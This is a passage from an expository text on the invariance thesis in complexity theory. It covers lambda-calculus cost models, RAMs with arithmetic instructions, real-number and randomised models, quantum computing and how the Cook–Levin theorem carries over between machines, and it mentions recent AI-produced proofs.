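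To derive the polynomial bound, suppose leftmost-outermost reduction takes k beta steps from a term of size s. Accattoli and Dal Lago showed that the number of useful replacements in a row is at most proportional to the number of beta steps so far, so the total is at most on the order of 1 + 2 + … + k, or k². Each replacement copies only a part of the original term, which adds at most about s symbols, so the term's size stays within the order of k²s. Testing whether a replacement is useful takes time polynomial in the size of the current term, so the whole simulation takes time polynomial in k and s. With k = 1,000 and s = 100, and ignoring constants, the simulation makes at most a million replacements and the term has at most 100 million symbols, whereas full copying could produce a term with around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols.

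The simulation in the other direction is easier. Accattoli and Dal Lago had shown in 2012 that a lambda term can simulate a Turing machine with a constant-factor increase in the number of steps. The simulation of the lambda calculus returns its result in compact form, but an algorithm can test two compact terms for equality in polynomial time without unfolding them, and the answer to a decision problem is simply "true" or "false". P is therefore the same class whether we define it by Turing machine steps or by leftmost-outermost beta steps.

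The theorem does not cover every way of counting steps. Leftmost-outermost reduction is inefficient because it repeats work that Lévy's strategy would share, but this repetition also keeps the work in each step small. Accattoli and Dal Lago thought the length of the shortest possible sequence of beta steps was unlikely to be a reasonable measure, since no algorithm can find that sequence in general.

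Researchers had known for much longer that the lambda calculus and Turing machines compute the same functions. As *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) recounts, Stephen Kleene proved in 1936 that every general recursive function, an early formal notion of a computable function, has a lambda term, and Turing showed in 1937 how a Turing machine can compute any function that has one. The proof about cost came 77 years after Turing's and needed a new technique, the theory of useful sharing. It came so late partly because polynomial time became a standard idea only in the 1960s and the invariance thesis dates from 1984. Still, for decades after researchers could state the question precisely, nobody proved that a time bound in one model carries over to the other.

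Later work improved the bound. Accattoli and colleagues built a machine for strong call-by-value evaluation whose running time on a RAM is linear in the number of beta steps and in the size of the starting term. On some terms, its running time is logarithmic in the number of steps, because it evaluates a shared subterm once for all its copies. *A Reversible Crumbling Abstract Machine for Plotkin's Call-by-Value* (2026) gives the same kind of linear bound for a machine that can also run backwards. Beta steps have become the usual unit for such analyses, according to *Closure Conversion, Flat Environments, and the Complexity of Abstract Machines* (2025), which uses them to study a compiler technique.

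### Memory

The strong form of the invariance thesis also requires that memory grow by at most a constant factor. Forster, Kunze and Roth (2019), in *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space*, proved this for weak call-by-value evaluation, measuring time by beta steps and space by the size of the largest term. They started from two simulations, neither of which is sufficient alone. Copying every argument in full keeps memory within a constant factor but can take exponential time. Storing arguments once and pointing to them takes polynomial time, but the pointers take up memory and get longer as the number of stored entries grows. With a million entries, each address needs about 20 binary digits, so a computation whose terms have a million symbols may need 20 million digits.

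The two failures never occur together, because when terms become very large, the memory allowance is large enough to hold the pointers. Forster, Kunze and Roth, in *The strong invariance thesis for a λ-calculus*, therefore alternate between the simulations. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, they run the copying simulation on a term of size s until it finishes or its memory use passes k²(s + k). If it passes that limit, they run the pointer simulation for k steps, and if that doesn't finish either, they move to the next k. The limit stops the copying simulation before it can take exponential time, and the pointer simulation runs only when the terms have become large enough to leave room for its pointers.

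This settled a disagreement about how to measure space. Accattoli had argued that the measure couldn't be the size of the term, because terms that grow exponentially would then use far more space than time, which is impossible on a Turing machine. Forster and colleagues answered that a simulation need not use all the memory the measure allows. A term that builds an exponentially large intermediate result and then returns "true" has an equivalent that uses only polynomial space. Their theorem covers computations that answer "true" or "false" and use at least linear space.

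The restriction to linear space matters for problems such as recognizing palindromes, which needs only about log n digits of working memory. If space is the size of the largest term, and the first term contains the input, every computation uses at least n. Accattoli and colleagues solved this in 2022 by leaving the input unchanged and counting only the working memory of a machine that evaluates the term. For about 15 years researchers had expected the answer to come from machines based on the geometry of interaction, a theory from logic, until a 2021 analysis showed that those machines use too much memory. The 2022 machine frees memory as soon as possible and stores data side by side, like cells on a tape, because linking the data with pointers would add a logarithmic factor. Without pointers it can't share its data structures, so it takes exponentially more time on some terms. Sharing makes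 the number of beta steps a reasonable measure of time, but it interferes with measuring small amounts of memory.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Most of these proofs leave out the construction of the Turing machine or RAM that does the simulating. In 2021 Forster and colleagues pointed out that Blelloch and Greiner had given no details of a proof, that a 2008 paper by Ugo Dal Lago and Simone Martini only sketched the machine, and that Accattoli and Dal Lago had left out the implementation. Forster's group supplied all the missing details for weak call-by-value evaluation and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. This was the first machine-checked proof that two standard models of computation are equivalent in time.

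Their theorem gives an explicit bound in each direction. If a term of size s finishes in i beta steps, a fixed Turing machine simulates it in at most p(i, s) steps, where p is a polynomial. If a Turing machine with a description of size m halts in i steps, a fixed lambda term simulates it in at most c·i·m + c beta steps, where c is a constant. The Coq proof covers only time, because its simulation uses pointers, which need an extra logarithmic factor of memory.

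Because P is the same on Turing machines and in the call-by-value lambda calculus, researchers can carry out formal proofs in whichever model is more convenient. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) quotes a team that, after writing about nineteen thousand lines of formal proof, judged Turing machines "inherently infeasible" for this kind of work. Lennard Gäher and Fabian Kunze later used the call-by-value lambda calculus instead to produce a machine-checked proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, a central result about satisfiability. Their choice of model does not change the meaning of the theorem. They found that analysing running time took much more work than proving that their translations gave correct answers.

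### Deriving the bound from postulates

All the results so far compare particular models, one pair at a time, and *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) observes that the literature often leaves the meaning of a "reasonable" machine vague. Dershowitz and Falkovich, in *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, instead set out postulates about algorithms and derived a polynomial bound for everything that satisfies them. The first three come from Yuri Gurevich, and the last adds that the algorithm must be effective:

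- An algorithm moves from state to state, and the current state determines the next.
- Every state consists of data and operations named in a fixed, finite vocabulary, and the algorithm works the same way however we represent the data.
- A fixed, finite list of expressions determines what changes, so one step can inspect and alter only a bounded amount of the state.
- The starting state has a finite description. Its data come from a few basic constructions, such as adding a letter to a string, and any further operations must be programmable from these.

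They count only basic operations as steps. A multiplication, for example, counts as one step for each digit operation that a program for multiplying performs.

Gurevich had proved that simple programs made of conditional assignments can imitate, step by step, any algorithm that satisfies his postulates. Size explosion is still a problem, because repeating the assignment t := f(t, t) doubles the written length of t each time. Dershowitz and Falkovich avoid this by storing each distinct subterm once and using pointers wherever it recurs. If t starts as a single symbol, n assignments produce a binary tree with 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 symbols but only n + 1 distinct subterms, so for n = 30 they store 31 items. Each step adds at most a fixed number of new subterms, and a RAM can simulate T steps in time on the order of T log T, provided the run is long compared with the input. Cook and Reckhow's simulation then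 gives a Turing machine that takes on the order of (T log T)² steps. Dershowitz and Falkovich state a looser bound, a little more than cubic.

Their theorem does not by itself settle the cost of a beta step, because one beta step may replace any number of occurrences of a variable, while the third postulate allows only a bounded change per step. To apply the theorem to the lambda calculus, we would first have to break beta steps into bounded ones and show that there aren't too many of them. Accattoli and Dal Lago solved this problem with useful sharing.

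The postulates exclude algorithms that work on arbitrary real numbers, since a real number may have no finite description. They also exclude parallel computation with no fixed limit on how much happens at once, and Dershowitz and Falkovich include quantum computing in this category. They exclude probabilistic algorithms, because their next state depends partly on chance, and interactive algorithms, which exchange information with their surroundings as they run. The agents of alignment theory are interactive, although one can treat each choice of action as a separate computation with the agent's history as its input.

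## Machines that do not fit: one-step arithmetic, real numbers and quantum computers

Cook and Reckhow left multiplication out of their random-access machine (RAM). Suppose we add an instruction that multiplies two registers and count it as one step, however large the numbers are. A program that starts with 2 and squares repeatedly gets 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. After k squarings the register holds 2 to the power 2ᵏ, which has 2ᵏ + 1 binary digits. Thirty squarings give more than a billion digits, and 300 give more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

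A Turing machine needs exponentially many steps just to write such a number down. Better multiplication methods can't help, because no method can take fewer steps than the answer has digits. This limit also applies to a method that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists among OpenAI's October 2026 results, which is slightly faster than the n log n steps of Harvey and van der Hoeven.

### Factoring with very long numbers

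Long numbers are useful because one instruction acts on all their digits at once. For example, two multiplications are enough to find the number of ways to choose zero, one, two, three or four things out of four. Squaring 101 twice gives 104,060,401, and reading this in pairs of digits gives the five answers, 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

Shamir (1977), in *Factoring Numbers in O(log n) Arithmetic Steps*, used a binary version of this trick to find a factor of any composite number N. His machine has a fixed number of registers and can add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers (dropping the remainder) in one step each. The algorithm works as follows:

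1. Raise 2ᴺ + 1 to the power N by repeated squaring. The results along the way contain, in separate blocks of digits, the numbers of combinations needed for the next step.
2. Build factorials by halving. For example, 8! is 70 × (4!)², where 70 is the number of ways to choose four things out of eight, and 4! is 6 × (2!)².
3. Find the smallest i for which N divides i!, by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie. For N = 35 this is 7, because 7! = 5,040 = 35 × 144, while 6! = 720 is not a multiple of 35.
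4. Take the greatest common divisor of N and i, which here is 7.

The last step always works for a composite N above 4. If i had no factor in common with N, N would already divide (i − 1)!, and i would not be the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by N. The common factor can't be N itself, because i is smaller than N. Computing each factorial separately would take on the order of (log N)² steps. Shamir arranged the search so that the factorial computations share most of their steps, which makes the total proportional to log N, the number of binary digits in N.

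The largest number in the registers, however, has about N² digits. A 60-bit N is around 10¹⁸, so the program takes a small multiple of 60 steps but needs a register with about 10³⁶ digits. Shamir warned in his abstract that, because the numbers are so large, the result does not show that a Turing machine can factor in polynomial time. He considered it mainly of theoretical interest.

### How the instruction set changes the answer

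In 1974 Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon showed what a RAM can decide in polynomial time if it can add, multiply and apply logical operations to the binary digits of its registers, with each operation counted as one step. It can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of decision problems that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains P, because a machine can't fill more cells than it has steps for, and nearly all theorists believe that it is much larger. Without multiplication, the same RAM can decide only the problems in P in polynomial time. This gives one answer to Cobham's question of whether it is harder to multiply than to add. If each counts as one step, a polynomial number of additions can't always replace a multiplication unless P = PSPACE.

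Other instruction sets give other classes, and mistakes about them went uncorrected for decades. In 1979, Arnold Schönhage showed how to reduce simulating a RAM program to the simpler case of a program without jumps. In *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers*, Brand (2018) found an error in a 1992 proof that relied on this method and supplied a new proof. He also found that Simon's 1981 result about machines with division was false, and that these machines are much more powerful than Simon had thought.

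| Instructions that count as one step | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Add, subtract and copy | P |
| Add, shift digits to the left by any amount and apply logic to the digits, with or without multiplication, subtraction and right shifts | PSPACE |
| The same, plus division without a remainder | Everything a Turing machine can solve in time 2^2^…^2, where the height of the tower is a polynomial in n |

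Left shifts alone can produce enormous numbers. Shifting 1 to the left by 1 place gives 2, shifting 1 by 2 places gives 4, and using each result as the next shift distance gives 16, 65,536 and then a number with 65,537 binary digits. But such numbers consist mostly of long runs of the same digit. Brand proved that the number of places where a digit can differ from its neighbour grows at most exponentially with the number of steps. A Turing machine can describe any of these places in a polynomial amount of memory and work out the digit there when needed, without storing the whole number.

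Division removes this limit. In decimal, 99,999,999 ÷ 99 = 1,010,101, so one division can turn a run of nines of any length into an alternating pattern. Patterns like this let a program treat one register as a row of equal blocks. *The RAM equivalent of P vs. RP* (Brand, 2018) describes how to store the entire history of a Turing machine in such a register, with one snapshot per block. A few logical operations move all the snapshots forward one step at the same time. The program then shifts the result by one block and compares it with the original. If the two match, every snapshot follows from the one before, and the program has checked the whole history in a fixed number of steps.

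Brand also considered giving the machine an extra input that can be any sufficiently large number. This number does not help a machine without division, but it lets a machine with division solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve at all, in a number of steps that does not depend on the input. The large number acts as a time limit for the simulated Turing machine, and the program answers correctly for all but finitely many choices of that number.

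### Two repairs

Under logarithmic cost, a RAM that can multiply solves the same problems in polynomial time as a Turing machine. A multiplication now counts as a number of steps equal to the combined length of its two factors. The k-th squaring therefore takes about 2ᵏ steps, and the thirty squarings that previously counted as thirty steps take about two billion in total. Shamir's algorithm takes exponential time again, because it operates on a register with N² digits.

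The word RAM limits the length of its registers instead, so a program has to split a long number across many words and multiply it piece by piece. With 64-bit words, a million-bit number takes up 15,625 words, and multiplying two such numbers by the school method takes about 244 million single-word multiplications. In theory the word length can't stay fixed at 64, because 64-bit addresses can reach only 2⁶⁴ registers and inputs can be longer. Theorists therefore let the word length grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. That is enough to address the input, but repeated squaring soon produces numbers too long for a single word.

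### Parallel machines agree with each other too

The multiplying RAM is one of several machines on which polynomial time equals PSPACE. Some of the others are parallel machines that can start new copies of themselves at every step, so that 2ᵏ processors are running after k steps. On others, called alternating Turing machines, a computation splits into branches, and the result of each split is yes either if all its branches give yes or if at least one does. This suits questions about games, such as whether White has a move that wins against every reply. Van Emde Boas called all these machines the second machine class, with Turing machines and ordinary RAMs as the first. The general claim behind the second class, known as the parallel computation thesis, is that time on a parallel machine corresponds to memory on a sequential one, up to a polynomial. *The second machine class 2* (van Emde Boas,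 1988) surveys the evidence for it.

A parallel machine can simulate a Turing machine that has s binary digits of memory in about s² steps. With 20 digits, the Turing machine has about a million possible configurations, ignoring its head positions and internal state. The parallel machine makes a table with a row and a column for each configuration, and marks every pair where the first leads to the second in a single step. It then makes a table for two steps by checking, for every pair a and b, whether a leads to some c that leads to b. Each further round doubles the number of steps covered, so 20 rounds cover about a million, which is as long as the Turing machine can run without repeating a configuration. If every combination of a, b and c has its own processor, about 10¹⁸ in all, each round takes about 20 steps to combine the answers in pairs, and the whole simulation takes about 400.

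In the other direction, a Turing machine can find the final state of one processor by working out the few earlier states it depends on, then the states those depend on, and so on, discarding each state after using it. This takes exponential time because the machine recomputes the same states many times. But it needs only about t² cells, where t is the parallel running time, because it stores one chain of t processors at a time and each processor's name has at most about t digits.

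Different machine models can therefore agree on classes other than P. A theorem that a problem can be solved in polynomial time on an alternating machine carries over to the multiplying RAM, just as theorems about P carry over from Turing machines to ordinary RAMs.

### Does "reasonable" just mean "agrees with Turing machines"?

This makes an old objection to the invariance thesis harder to dismiss. If theorists exclude the multiplying RAM because a Turing machine can't simulate it in polynomial time, the thesis is true by definition. Someone who started from parallel machines could have called those reasonable and judged Turing machines too slow.

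One reply is that a step should do a limited amount of work. The product of two numbers with a million digits each depends on all two million digits, so an instruction that multiplies numbers of any length does an unlimited amount of work in one step. So does a machine whose processors double in number at every step. We can say this without mentioning Turing machines. Dershowitz and Falkovich derive from postulates that a condition of this kind, together with a finite starting state, is enough for a polynomial bound.

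But a machine can be reasonable without a bound on the work done in each step. Accattoli and Dal Lago proved that the number of leftmost-outermost beta steps in the lambda calculus is a reasonable measure of time, even though a single beta step can copy an argument any number of times. Bounded work per step explains why the usual machines agree, but it doesn't work as a definition of "reasonable" because it would wrongly exclude the lambda calculus.

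Another reply is that physics limits how many devices can contribute to a computation. No signal travels faster than light, so in time t only devices within a distance proportional to t can affect the result. They occupy a volume proportional to t³. If each device has some minimum size, at most about t³ of them can contribute, far fewer than 2ᵗ for large t. The same limits make it impossible to build a machine with 2³⁰⁰ processors or a register with 2³⁰⁰ digits.

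This second reply makes the thesis a claim about which computers can exist, so experiments and engineering could refute it. Quantum computers are the most serious candidate for a counterexample.

### Computing with real numbers

Scientists and engineers mostly compute with real numbers, such as lengths and temperatures, whose digits may never end. Theorists have not settled on one machine model for this kind of computation, and the two leading models differ both in what they can compute and in how long it takes.

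In 1989, Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a machine whose registers hold exact real numbers. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare them in one step each. In the bit model, which goes back to Turing, a program can read only finitely many binary places of the input x, though as many as it needs, and it must be able to produce the answer to any number of places m. The program runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of m.

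The exponential function eˣ, for x between 0 and 1, is easy to approximate in the bit model. The program adds up terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, and 18 terms are enough for 50 binary places. The Blum–Shub–Smale machine can't compute eˣ exactly. Along any path, a program does a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, so its output on that path is a ratio of two polynomials, and eˣ does not equal such a ratio on any interval.

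Testing whether x is negative is easier on the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, which needs one comparison. In the bit model, no program can do it for every x. If x is exactly 0, every digit the program reads is 0, however many it reads, so it can never rule out a tiny negative number.

The Blum–Shub–Smale machine also allows any real number as a constant in a program. Suppose the k-th binary digit of a constant is 1 if the k-th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program can read that digit by doubling the constant k times, subtracting 1 whenever the result reaches 1. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do.

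Theorists knew that Turing machines and RAMs compute the same functions before they compared the machines' speeds. The bit model and the exact model of real-number computation do not compute the same functions, so they cannot fully simulate each other, even with exponential overhead. Mark Braverman and Stephen Cook argued in 2006 that the bit model is the better foundation for scientific computing. Researchers still use the exact model in algebra and geometry, where they want to count operations without worrying about rounding.

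Researchers can still build on earlier results, but they have to state which model a theorem applies to, and they need an extra condition to transfer it to another model. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving n linear equations in n unknowns, takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations. This count alone doesn't establish polynomial time on a Turing machine, because the numbers could grow too long, as they do in repeated squaring. But Edmonds proved in 1967 that the intermediate numbers need only a polynomial number of digits if the program keeps its fractions in lowest terms, so the problem is in P.

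Some of the agreement between definitions that supports P also exists within the bit model. Bournez, Durand and Ouazzani (2018), in *Recursion schemes, discrete differential equations and characterization of polynomial time computation*, describe earlier work that defined polynomial-time computation on real numbers using only polynomial differential equations instead of Turing machines. They did something similar for whole numbers, replacing the derivative with the change from f(x) to f(x + 1). Linear equations of this kind define exactly the polynomial-time functions if the computation advances with the length of x, not its value.

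A recent theorem about one-step arithmetic gives an idea of how much can be lost between models. The determinant and the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers are both sums of n! products, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign. The determinant can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial number is enough for the permanent. This was Leslie Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, from the 1970s. It is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

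The new lower bound applies to circuits that only add and multiply. A Turing machine can also inspect the digits of the numbers, so P versus NP remains open. Theorists had regarded the newly proved conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP for almost fifty years, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the proof raised his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

### Machines that toss coins

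A randomised machine can toss a coin at each step and use the result. The class BPP contains the decision problems that such a machine solves in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. The 1/3 is arbitrary, because the machine can run the program many times and take the majority answer. After a thousand runs, the probability that the majority is wrong is below 10⁻²⁴.

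A Turing machine can replace the coin tosses by trying every possible sequence of them, but T tosses have 2ᵀ sequences. No one has found a general simulation with polynomial overhead, so randomised machines might violate the invariance thesis. Most theorists expect that they don't, and that P = BPP. One reason is that a sufficiently hard computational problem would let a machine generate bits that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin tosses. Another is that coin tosses have turned out to be unnecessary for some problems. Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen found a fast randomised test for prime numbers in the 1970s, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test that needs no coin tosses.

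Whether P equals BPP is still open, but the corresponding question about memory has been answered. L is the class of decision problems solvable with a constant multiple of log n cells of working memory, and BPL is the class solvable with the same amount of memory by machines that also toss coins and run in polynomial time. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that L = BPL. Aaronson called L = BPL one of the great conjectures about removing randomness "short of P=BPP" and wrote that nobody had seriously doubted it.

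A typical problem in BPL is to estimate the probability that a random walk through a network of n points ends at a given point after n moves. A randomised machine can simulate many such walks and count how many end there, storing little more than its current position and the count. The best earlier method without coin tosses needed slightly less than (log n)^1.5 cells, and the new theorem reduces this to a constant multiple of log n. For a network of a million points, log n is about 20 and (log n)^1.5 is about 89, ignoring constants.

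Turing machines and RAMs can still simulate each other efficiently when both can toss coins, so P versus BPP has the same answer on all of them. With one-step arithmetic on long numbers, whether randomness helps depends on which operations the machine has. Brand studied RAMs that can draw a random whole number below any limit the program chooses. If the machine has addition, left shifts and bitwise logic but no division, random numbers let it solve more problems in polynomial time. If it also has division, they make no difference. Both results are proved, while P versus BPP is still open, but neither shows whether randomness helps in general.

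### Quantum computers

The state of a quantum computer with n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones. For 50 qubits, the list has about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. Each operation acts on only a few qubits but can change the whole list. Measuring the qubits yields just one string, at random, with a probability that depends on its amplitude. An algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, which works only for problems with a suitable structure.

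Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can factor integers in polynomial time. To factor N, his algorithm picks a smaller number a and looks at the remainders when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N. These repeat after some period r. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, …, so r is 4. If r is even, the algorithm computes a to the power r/2, which is 49 here, and finds the greatest common divisor of N with the number just below it and with the number just above it. For 48 and 15 this is 3, and for 50 and 15 it is 5. Some choices of a fail, and the algorithm then tries another.

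Shor's algorithm needs the quantum computer only to find the period, which can be about as large as N. Like Shamir's algorithm, it relies on repeated squaring, but it divides by N after each squaring and keeps only the remainder, so the numbers never have more than about twice as many digits as N. The number of operations is roughly proportional to the cube of the number of digits in N, and each acts on a few qubits, so Shor's algorithm meets the bounded-work condition that excludes Shamir's.

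This alone does not refute the weak invariance thesis, because nobody has proved that no classical machine can factor in polynomial time. Refuting the physical version of the thesis would also require a quantum computer that can run the algorithm on long numbers, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) notes that no such machine exists yet.

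The classical side of the comparison moved quickly in the autumn of 2026:

- **Practice.** An Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number, in September. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the 2,048-digit binary numbers common in encryption are still out of reach of classical computers.
- **Algorithms without randomness.** Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, gave a computer-checked proof that for every k, a Turing machine can factor an n-digit binary number in at most a constant times 2^(n/k) steps, where the constant depends on k. The previous best was about 2^(n/5).
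- **Algorithms with randomness.** Google's AI system Cogentic produced a method that never gives a wrong answer and provably matches the form of the running time that researchers had only estimated for the fastest practical method, the number field sieve. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reported that a constant in its exponent is far larger than the sieve's, so it brings no practical gain.

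None of these running times is polynomial, since 2^(n/k) outgrows every fixed power of n, however large k is. But Rousseau's result carries over between machines. Squaring 2^(n/k) gives 2^(2n/k), which is the same kind of bound with k halved. Since the theorem holds for every k, it would also hold on any machine that squares the running time.

An unpublished polynomial-time classical method for factoring may exist. In late November rumours spread that an AI company had found one, and on 2 December US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that no AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that breaks RSA, whose security depends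 on factoring being hard. If someone publishes a polynomial-time classical algorithm for factoring, Shor's algorithm will no longer be a reason to think that quantum computers break the thesis, but other reasons will remain, such as the difficulty of simulating molecules and other quantum systems on classical computers.

Theorists can say more about where quantum speed-ups come from if they count only how many digits of the input a program reads. In November 2026 an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The proof implies that, for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can't reduce this count by more than a polynomial factor on most random inputs, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Larger reductions need special inputs, such as the repeating sequence in Shor's algorithm.

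Complexity theorists kept P when Shor's algorithm appeared. They already had a separate class for quantum machines, BQP, which contains the decision problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani had defined it in 1993 using a quantum version of the Turing machine, and in the same year Andrew Yao proved that circuits of quantum gates give the same class. In adiabatic computing, a later model, engineers slowly change the forces on a quantum system until its lowest-energy state encodes the answer. In measurement-based computing, another later model, they prepare a fixed state of many qubits and compute only by measuring the qubits one at a time. Although both models look quite different from circuits, each can simulate circuits and be simulated by them with polynomial overhead, so BQP is the same for all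 of these models.

Quantum computers do not affect theorems about P, because P is defined by classical machines. If engineers build large quantum computers and factoring turns out not to be in P, the only claim that will be false is that P contains every problem a physical device can solve efficiently. BQP could replace P in that claim.

A Turing machine with enough time can solve any problem that a quantum computer can. Bernstein and Vazirani proved that BQP lies within PSPACE. The amplitude of an output string is a sum over all the computational paths that lead to it, and a Turing machine can add up the paths one by one, storing only the current path and the running total. With T operations there may be around 2ᵀ paths, so this takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. A proof that BQP is larger than P would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

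## Satisfiability: how a theorem proved on one machine holds for the others

Clique is the problem of deciding whether a network of points and lines contains k points with a line between every two of them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. With 100 points and k = 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20 points to try. But if someone finds such a group and names its points, others can confirm the answer by checking 190 pairs.

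NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers all have short proofs of this kind. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time algorithm that takes an input and a string of at most polynomial length, called a certificate, and accepts some certificate for the input exactly when the answer is yes. Checking a certificate is a polynomial-time computation, so machine models that give the same class P also give the same class NP. NP contains P, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. It is still not known whether the two classes are equal.

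Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula true. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". For example, (x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) is satisfiable, because it is true when y and z are true, whatever the value of x. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible lists of values, and a list that makes the formula true is called a certificate. 3-SAT is the same problem with at most three literals per clause.

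A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation of inputs that preserves the answer. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would prove that P = NP. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook showed that satisfiability is NP-complete. Leonid Levin independently found a similar theorem in the Soviet Union.

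### Writing a computation as a formula

The proof has to handle every problem in NP, and the only thing these problems share is that a machine can check their certificates. Cook therefore turned the checking into a formula. If a one-tape Turing machine checks certificates for some problem in T steps, where T is at most a fixed power of the input length n, we can write the contents of its tape after each step as one row of a table. The head can't get past cell T in T steps, so the table has about T rows and T columns.

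Here is the beginning of such a table for the one-tape palindrome machine on the input 0110. It needs no certificate, but its steps look the same as those of any other machine:

```
start     A0   1    1    0    _
step 1    _    B1   1    0    _
step 2    _    1    B1   0    _
step 3    _    1    1    B0   _
```

The letter marks the head's position and gives the machine's state. A is the starting state, B means "carrying a 0 to the right", and _ is a blank cell. An entry is either a plain tape symbol or a symbol combined with a state, so a machine with three tape symbols and five states has 3 + 3 × 5 = 18 possible entries. The number of possible entries, K, depends on the program but not on the input.

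The formula has one variable for each row, column and possible entry, which makes about KT² variables. One of them, for example, is true if cell 3 contains B1 after step 2. The clauses make sure that the variables describe a correct computation that ends in "yes":

| What the clauses require | Total size, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Every place in the table has at least one entry | T²K |
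| No place has two entries | T²K² |
| The first row has the head at the start, then the input, then any certificate | T |
| The last row has the machine in its accepting state | T |
| Each row follows from the one above | T²K⁶ |

The last requirement breaks down into small local checks. The head moves at most one cell per step, so a cell's next content depends only on its current content and that of its two neighbours. It is enough to check every window of three adjacent entries and the three entries below them. In the table above, the window with B1, 1, 0 over 1, B1, 0 is legal. A window with 1, 1, 0 over 1, 0, 0 is illegal because a symbol has changed with no head nearby. For each illegal combination and each position in the table, the formula contains a clause that forbids those six entries from occurring together there. With K = 18 there are at most about 34 million combinations, so each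 window may need a large number of clauses, but that number does not depend on the length of the input.

The clauses for the first row fix the input but let the certificate cells hold any symbols from the certificate's alphabet. A satisfying assignment therefore contains an accepted certificate and a record of the machine checking it. Conversely, any accepted certificate gives a satisfying assignment, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes. Its size is proportional to T², or T² log T if we count the digits needed to number the variables.

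Cook's own formula was longer because he kept the position of the head in separate variables, so he needed clauses to prevent the head from being on two cells at once. With one clause for each pair of cells, T = 1,000 requires about 500,000 clauses at each step and 500 million in total, while the whole table has only a million entries. Van Emde Boas points out that this makes the formula cubic in T, and that combining the state with the scanned symbol avoids the problem. The extra length doesn't affect NP-completeness, because T³ is also polynomial in n.

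We turn this formula into a 3-SAT formula by splitting the long clauses. The clause (a or b or c or d) becomes (a or b or z) and (not z or c or d), where z is a new variable. Some choice of z makes both new clauses true exactly when at least one of the original literals is true. A clause with six literals becomes four clauses this way, so the formula grows only by a constant factor.

### A slow machine for the proof and a fast one for the algorithms

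The small windows work because a one-tape machine can do so little in one step. A RAM can copy from any register to any other, so an entry in its table could depend on one too far away to fit in the same small window. A machine with several tapes has a similar problem, because its heads can be far apart. Van Emde Boas thinks the simplicity of each step is a main reason theorists use Turing machines, mostly to prove that problems are hard. But people who design algorithms for satisfiability, like other algorithm designers, write them for RAMs.

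The simulations from earlier sections connect RAMs to Turing machines. Suppose a RAM checks certificates for some problem in time nᵃ at logarithmic cost. A Turing machine with several tapes can do the same in about n²ᵃ steps, and one with a single tape in about n⁴ᵃ. The formula that encodes the single-tape computation then has length about n⁸ᵃ, ignoring constants and logarithms. If some RAM algorithm decides satisfiability in time Nᵈ for formulas of length N, a RAM can solve the original problem in time n⁸ᵃᵈ. With a = 2 and d = 3, this is n⁴⁸.

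Such an algorithm would be impractical, but the theorem requires only that the exponent be fixed. If P ≠ NP, satisfiability has no polynomial-time algorithm on a one-tape machine, on a RAM, or in the lambda calculus when time is measured in leftmost-outermost steps. Theorists could have proved this separately for each machine by finding a suitable formula for each, but one proof is enough because the machines can simulate one another with only polynomial slowdown.

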